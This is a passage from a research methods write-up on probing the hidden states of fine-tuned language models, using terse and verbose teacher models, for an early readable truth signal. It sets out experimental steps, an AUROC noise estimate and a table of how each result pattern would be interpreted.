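5. Use both a linear probe and a small nonlinear one, and report the control-task score of each.
6. Measure how well a word-count classifier and a separate language model can predict the label from the text available at each position. Give the verbose teacher's text to the base model and probe that as well.
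7. Repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds. The difference between the teachers should be clearly larger than the differences between copies trained in the same format.
8. Push the state at the last prompt token along the truth direction and along many random directions, and let the model write its response afresh each time.

Some of the noise comes from the test questions. With *m* true and *n* false conclusions, the standard error of the AUROC of a probe that is only guessing is about

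√((*m* + *n* + 1)/(12*mn*)),

if the examples are independent. With 200 of each, this is 0.029. The verbose teacher's invented score of 0.58 is then almost three standard errors above guessing, so it probably reflects a real but weak signal. The conclusions come in pairs from the same puzzles, however, which makes this formula only a rough guide. Resampling whole puzzles would give a better estimate.

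### What the results would support

The first five rows of the table refer to new probes at the last prompt token. "High" and "low" mean clear differences that persist across seeds.

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Base low, terse high, verbose low | Terse training added readable truth information that verbose training did not. Neither removed any. |
| Base high, terse high, verbose low | Verbose training made the answer less readable there. If nonlinear probes agree, this is good evidence of a loss. |
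| Base high, terse low, verbose low | Fine-tuning reduced readability in both formats, so verbosity is probably not the cause. |
| Base low, terse high, verbose high | Both formats led to an early answer, and the proposed effect is absent on this task. |
| All three low | The task may be too hard to solve in one pass, or the probes may be unsuitable. The comparison is uninformative. |
| Verbose low at the last prompt token but high at the pre-answer token, with text-only readers equally high | The written text is enough to explain the late score. |
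| The same, with text-only readers much lower | The late states make something readable that those readers did not find in the text. |
| Pushes along the truth direction change answers much more often than random pushes | The direction can influence the answer from that token. |
| High probe score, but the pushes have no special effect | The truth value is readable, but there is no evidence that the model uses it. |

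None of these results would show that the verbose teacher lacks the knowledge to solve the puzzle. In the invented example, it might solve nearly every puzzle once it starts writing, despite its low early score.

To test the narrower claim that the verbose teacher *cannot* solve the puzzle without writing, the researcher could ask it to answer immediately. Success would show that it has the ability, as when Qwen3-32B's immediate answers were more accurate than the best early probes. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the teacher has been trained never to respond that way. A short period of terse fine-tuning could help settle this. If the verbose teacher needs far fewer examples than the base model to learn to answer new puzzles immediately, it probably already had much of the ability, even though the probe at its last prompt token found almost nothing.
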